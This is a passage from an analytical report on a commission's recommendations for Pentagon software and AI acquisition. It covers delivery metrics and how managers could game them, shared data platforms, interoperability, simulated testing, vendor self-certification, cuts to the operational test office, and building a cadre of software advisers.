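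The reformers are probably right that the budget labels fit software work poorly. The budget would classify the convoy office's bug fixes and drone feature as different kinds of spending, even though the same engineers did both. But after several years of pilots, the Pentagon still can't say how much faster the office would deliver with one account. The appropriators' demand for numbers is reasonable, even if their reluctance to add pilots has made the numbers harder to get.

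### Measuring delivery

The seventh recommendation is the most concrete part of the commission's report. It lists eleven measures, many with numbers attached. The report draws on the yearly industry study by DORA, a Google research program, and cites a Navy office's existing measures as a model. The measures would apply to most acquisition programs, including the software inside ships and aircraft, and the services would share the results every quarter or year.

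Here are five of the main measures, with results for a hypothetical program:

| Measure | Goal | Hypothetical result |
|---|---|---|
| Releases to users | More than one a week | 40 a year: missed |
| Time from start of development to first release | Under six months | Five months: met |
| Time to repair a critical fault | Under a day | 18 hours: met |
| Share of changes that cause disruption | Under 10 percent | 6 of 40, or 15 percent: missed |
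| Users who rate the software as high value | Over 80 percent | 85 percent: met |

The program misses two goals, but its manager could meet both by splitting each release in two, without improving anything. The program would then have 80 releases a year, and if each of the same six faults affected only one release, its failure rate would fall to 7.5 percent.

Other measures are just as easy to game. A program can shorten the time to its first release by declaring a later start to development, or by releasing something trivial. It can shorten its repair times by calling fewer faults critical. The commission also wants programs to count how often applications exchange data through their interfaces and to aim for growth every month, but one badly written application that keeps requesting the same data would raise the count. Even accurate counts can mislead, as with the background investigation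 system that reported five times as many releases under BA-8 but was years behind its original schedule.

Some of the goals also suit a website better than a weapon. A submarine on patrol can't take weekly updates, and an aircraft's flight controls need safety checks that may take longer than a week. If 9 percent of changes to an office application cause brief outages, users will be annoyed, but the same rate in a missile's guidance software could kill people. McNamara and her co-authors partly anticipate this. They describe the failure goal as "heavily domain dependent", acknowledge that speed and quality can conflict, and tell the Pentagon to tailor the levels to its own conditions. But they don't suggest levels for any type of weapon, and setting those is most of the difficult work. Even the BA-8 programs, chosen partly for their modern methods, were far from weekly releases. In early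 2022 the Pentagon said they delivered new capabilities at least once a year, and some did so several times a year.

The Pentagon was already collecting some of this information when the commission reported. Programs on the Software Acquisition Pathway had to report certain measures, and in the fiscal 2023 authorization act Congress had required a report on delivery times for those programs and for business systems. The commission recommended extending measurement to software bought under other rules. The House subcommittee's 2026 draft would go further for AI by setting a goal of making new AI systems available on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon would have to measure how long approval and deployment take and report to Congress every year through fiscal 2030.

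Measures like these could help settle the dispute over budget accounts, but the commission hardly connects the two. It intends the measures mainly for internal use and says only that the Pentagon "might" share some of them with Congress. The proposal would have been stronger if it had offered them to appropriators in exchange for flexible funding. The measures would need common definitions, an outside check and a few years of results from before the change, so that Congress could compare each program with its earlier performance.

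Delivery measures would still give appropriators only part of the information they want. For the BA-8 pilots, Senate appropriators asked for performance data, comparisons with similar programs, and a breakdown of actual spending by activity against the original plan. A count of releases can't provide that breakdown, so a program with a single account would also have to record planned and actual spending separately for new features and upkeep.

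## Supplying the data, testing and skilled people

A program with a clear need and flexible funding must also have data, a place to test its software and staff who can tell good software from bad. Five of the commission's nine recommendations cover these.

### Shared data and tools

Many of the Pentagon's AI projects never get past the prototype stage. McNamara and colleagues say this is partly because teams can't easily find other units' data, code or models, so they build small custom projects that nobody else can reuse. When a project's leader leaves, the successor often starts over.

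The first recommendation would give much of the job of fixing this to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's shared data and AI work. The CDAO would buy and maintain common platforms with data sets ready for training, models that other teams can adapt, and tools for running and monitoring them. Each service would appoint a liaison to find out what the CDAO offers, and would spend its own money on specialized tools that the CDAO is unlikely to buy.

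The commission's example is the Army's 101st Airborne Division, which wants software to recognize targets and help commanders plan. The division's leaders first ask the CDAO and the Army's chief information officer what already exists. They receive infrared sensor data that is ready for training, along with language models that can draft possible courses of action. The division uses these, then considers moving its existing AI work onto a shared platform.

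How much time this saves depends on how closely the shared data resemble what the division's own sensors record. A model trained on infrared images of tanks in a desert may miss the same tanks in a snowy forest, and the division would then have to collect and label new images.

The commission's estimate of the amount of available data is a rough extrapolation. McNamara and her co-authors start from a Congressional Research Service figure of 22 terabytes a day in 2017 and assume that the volume doubles every two years, which gives 22 × 2⁴ = 352 terabytes a day in 2025. They equate 22 terabytes with more than 19 million photos and 352 terabytes with up to 88 million, which is inconsistent because sixteen times the data would be equivalent to about 300 million photos of the same size. They also don't estimate how much of the data is usable, which matters more to the 101st than the total.

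When the commission reported, the CDAO answered directly to the deputy secretary of defense, but on 14 August 2025 the deputy secretary placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to a CDAO notice (2025). Some analysts feared the change would bury the Pentagon's AI work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), but the office's acting deputy, Andrew Mapes, said it was helping the CDAO move faster. In January 2026 Hegseth chose Cameron Stanley, who had come from Amazon Web Services, to lead the office (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Names Cameron Stanley Next AI Chief*).

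In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Officials said its mission and existing programs would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that experts urged the office to publish as much about its work as the CDAO had.

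Funding for some of its main projects is growing. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion in extra money for the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that grew out of Project Maven. It also requested $60 million for a browser-based command center that the CDAO would offer to troops with weak connections, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

Hegseth gave his main orders on data sharing in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. The services and agencies had 30 days to send catalogs of their data, system interfaces and access methods to the CDAO. The CDAO may now direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security rules. Anyone who refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal to the research under secretary within seven days.

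These powers are stronger than those the commission requested, which mostly concerned money and coordination. But the duty to keep catalogs dates from a May 2021 memo, and Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) described central access to data as a four-year-old goal. The seven-day rule may therefore matter more than the new deadline for catalogs, because it makes refusing to share data slightly harder than sharing it.

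The Pentagon has made some progress. In *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the CDAO's chief told a House subcommittee that his office was turning Advana, the Pentagon's main analytics system, into a War Data Platform for operations and intelligence. He said his staff had opened two-way sharing of some logistics and personnel data during the war with Iran. In September 2026 the platform received a clean audit opinion on its financial controls, according to Newsroom America. That is useful for the Pentagon's accounts, but the auditors didn't check whether a unit like the 101st could find training data.

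### Making systems work together

A drone that spots a target helps a ship only if their software can exchange data. McNamara and her co-authors say that programs often develop their systems separately and first test the links between them during large exercises, which are poorly suited to fixing technical problems.

The commission's second recommendation relies on the modular open systems approach, which means building a system from separable, replaceable parts with published interfaces. Congress had already written this approach into law in the fiscal 2017 defense authorization act. The commission wanted each service's chief information officer to enforce it wherever practical.

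Each service would also make one acquisition office responsible for finding gaps between systems, first in simulation, and for buying software to bridge them. This may be the more useful half of the recommendation, because published interfaces solve only part of the problem. Two systems can exchange a target's position in the right format but assign different ages to the reading. An office that tests the whole chain from sensor to weapon is more likely to catch that error.

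In the AI strategy, Hegseth told managers who buy AI to enforce modular designs and provide enough documentation for other companies to connect their products "without prime contractor support". This is firmer than the commission's wording but covers only AI. The law firm Holland & Knight expects vendors to face pressure to expose their interfaces and data formats while trying to protect their trade secrets (Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026)). It also reports that each portfolio of programs must set aside money for software upgrades and replacement modules from fiscal 2028. This funding could matter as much as the technical rules, since managers need money to replace parts.

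### Simulated ranges and self-certification

The third recommendation concerns testing. Testers on a live range can watch a real drone fly, but if something goes wrong, "the field doesn’t tell you why", McNamara said at the report's launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experts*. In a simulation, engineers can repeat the failed flight, changing one thing at a time, such as the wind or the strength of enemy jamming, until they find the cause. They can also run thousands of flights that would be too expensive or too secret to stage outdoors.

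The commission wanted the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges, to provide this digital infrastructure to units that buy commercial technology. In its example, the Defense Innovation Unit uses simulated swarms to compare drones from competing companies. The commission suggests that early tests could also reveal malicious code in a commercial component. That is optimistic, because code written to wait for a wartime signal might do nothing in a simulation.

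A simulation also depends on its designers' assumptions. If the designers underestimate enemy jamming, every drone will look better than it is, so testers still need live flights to check the simulation. The commission doesn't propose closing the live ranges.

The commission also wanted developmental and operational testers to work in joint teams. Developmental testers check whether a product meets its design, and operational testers check whether ordinary troops can use it in realistic conditions. The teams would share data and tools from early development until after the product enters service. GAO's work supports involving testers sooner. According to a letter to Hegseth from two Democrats in Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), GAO found in December 2025 that the policies for the Pentagon's main weapon-buying routes largely left out practices such as involving testers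 early. The lawmakers wrote that the department had addressed none of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

The most contentious idea is self-certification. The center would work with industry on ways for "more mature vendors", which have invested in advanced testing, to certify that their products meet agreed thresholds. A company that runs thousands of automated tests on each release could then ship an update without waiting for a government team to repeat them.

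One objection is that vendors would be judging their own products. McNamara and her co-authors don't say who would audit the results, how a vendor could lose the privilege or whether it would extend to software that selects targets. A safer version would let vendors run most of the tests while the government kept some scenarios secret and reran a sample of the vendors' tests.

### Speed and independence

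Ukraine illustrates the case for faster testing. Esper said at the launch that drone makers there rewrite their software overnight when the threat changes. If a test takes months, troops spend those months with software that no longer works against the enemy. Albon's *In the wake of Hegseth’s software memo, experts eye further change* quotes Jason Brown of the software firm Applied Intuition, who said that testing "needs to be completely reworked" and that even the testers recognize the problem.

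Hegseth has gone further than the commission. He described barriers in testing and data sharing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The AI strategy set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. He also wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

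The argument for independent testing comes from past failures. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air defense gun failed its tests. The director reports to Congress and the defense secretary, not to the officials whose programs the office evaluates.

The commission's testing recommendation doesn't name the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. On 27 May 2025, two months after the commission reported, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian posts and end its contractor support within a week. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and he put the savings at more than $300 million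 a year. The office had been authorized 126 civilian posts and had filled 106, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO found that the number of authorized posts had risen to 45 by January 2026.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reported that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office closed its directorate for emerging technologies but created new units for cyber and space, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

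The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Staff cuts don't explain all of that drop, because some programs had finished testing, ended or merged. GAO reported a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented flaws, but it did not identify a case of this happening. Its evidence on the risk came largely from the office's own staff, who have an interest in stressing the harm but are also best placed to see it.

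Outsiders now have less information. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the office had removed all its public reports from its website.

Simulations and joint teams could help a smaller test office do more. Self-certification would put more pressure on the office, because someone with no stake in the sale has to check the vendors' claims. The commission made its proposal before the cuts, which make self-certification riskier.

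AI makes testing harder. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, so testers may have only weeks to examine each one. Testers also need to try each model with the people who will use it. Stanley recalled that Project Maven's engineers were right that AI could search drone video for threats, but that even the best models were useless to analysts who had to switch between eight disconnected screens. A trial with analysts would have exposed this problem, which accuracy tests alone could have missed.

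Stanley's evidence from the war with Iran is incomplete for a different reason. He said Maven and the War Data Platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting times "from days into seconds", and he concluded that the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare works. But he gave no figures for wrong identifications or for how often operators rejected the software's suggestions, so Congress can't tell from his evidence how often the system is wrong.

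### Buyers who understand software

The commission thought the Pentagon needed people who could judge software more than it needed people who could write it. Sweatt said software literacy means knowing what to ask a vendor about a product's limits, inputs, outputs and dependencies. Nurkin wanted "trilingual" staff who understand software, the needs of troops and procurement rules. Few people know all three, but he thought someone who knew one could quickly learn the basics of the others.

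This makes sense for a department that plans to buy most of its software. A contracting officer who asks early whether other companies' products can read a system's data may prevent years of dependence on one vendor, which a military programmer can do much less about once the contract is signed.

The eighth recommendation would create a course of about a week for senior leaders, designed with universities, and add software teaching at military schools. It would also expand software career paths and place some staff in companies for several months. In the commission's example, a Navy officer spends six months at a software company and then helps a combatant command use its software better. Success would mean higher "software and technical literacy", but the commission proposes no way to test for it.

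Hegseth's March 2025 order on software buying by itself created some demand for training. Within weeks, the number of people using an Air Force app about Commercial Solutions Openings at one time rose from around 200 to nearly 3,000, an official told Albon. By May 2026 the Pentagon had also trained more than 30,000 people through GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI models, though this training was in using AI models, not buying them. The portal had 1.2 million users, about 40 for every person trained.

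AI tools that write code strengthen the commission's argument. As these tools let more staff who can't program produce working software, the scarce skill will be judging whether that software is correct and secure. That skill is hard to learn in a week, which is a good reason to have experienced engineers nearby.

### A cadre of advisers

In the fiscal 2022 authorization act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create a software cadre, but the department funded only a handful of people. The commission wanted 50 to 100 experienced engineers in program offices, software factories and military commands. One of these advisers might warn a program manager that a vendor's early design choice will make the product harder to certify later.

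Modigliani said at the launch that the Pentagon had about 2,000 acquisition programs, which works out to one adviser for every 20 to 40 programs. These engineers would have to concentrate on the most urgent problems, and the commission suggested that they rotate.

The commission conceded that the Pentagon would struggle to compete with software companies for senior people. It hoped to attract engineers with ten to fifteen years of experience who value public service, some for short or part-time assignments. It also proposed that the services commission engineers directly into the reserves, at ranks up to general, as they do with doctors and lawyers.

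The Army tried something similar in June 2025, when it made four senior technology figures lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They included executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI. Critics objected that the new officers would advise the Army while working for companies that sell to it or hope to. The Army replied that it would keep them out of matters involving their employers. That addresses contracts better than general advice, since an executive who persuades the Army to buy more AI may help an employer without being involved in a contract.

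The commission's engineers would be less senior, but their conflicts of interest could be more direct because they would work inside program offices and might see rival companies' designs. McNamara and her co-authors acknowledge the risk of giving companies an unfair advantage and want conflict-of-interest rules reviewed, but they don't propose specific safeguards for that review.

The cuts to the test office show how quickly the Pentagon can lose technical staff. In the 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth ordered the use of special hiring and pay powers for AI roles and gave the services and agencies 60 days to submit plans. Holland & Knight reports that engineers from Tech Force, a program run by the government's personnel office, were also to work on the War Data Platform. These measures could bring in many engineers, but Hegseth did not mention the software cadre or tell the services to place advisers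 in program offices.

One recent appointment is closer to what the commission had in mind. Sonu Shankar, a cybersecurity industry veteran, advised Pentagon leaders through its BOND program and became principal deputy chief information officer in August 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Sonu Shankar appointed as Pentagon principal deputy CIO*). The commission's main measures of success for the cadre are "an increased number" of software experts over two years and a pipeline of future recruits. Since the Pentagon started with only a handful of experts, it could meet the first measure by March 2027 with a few more hires and still be far short of 50.
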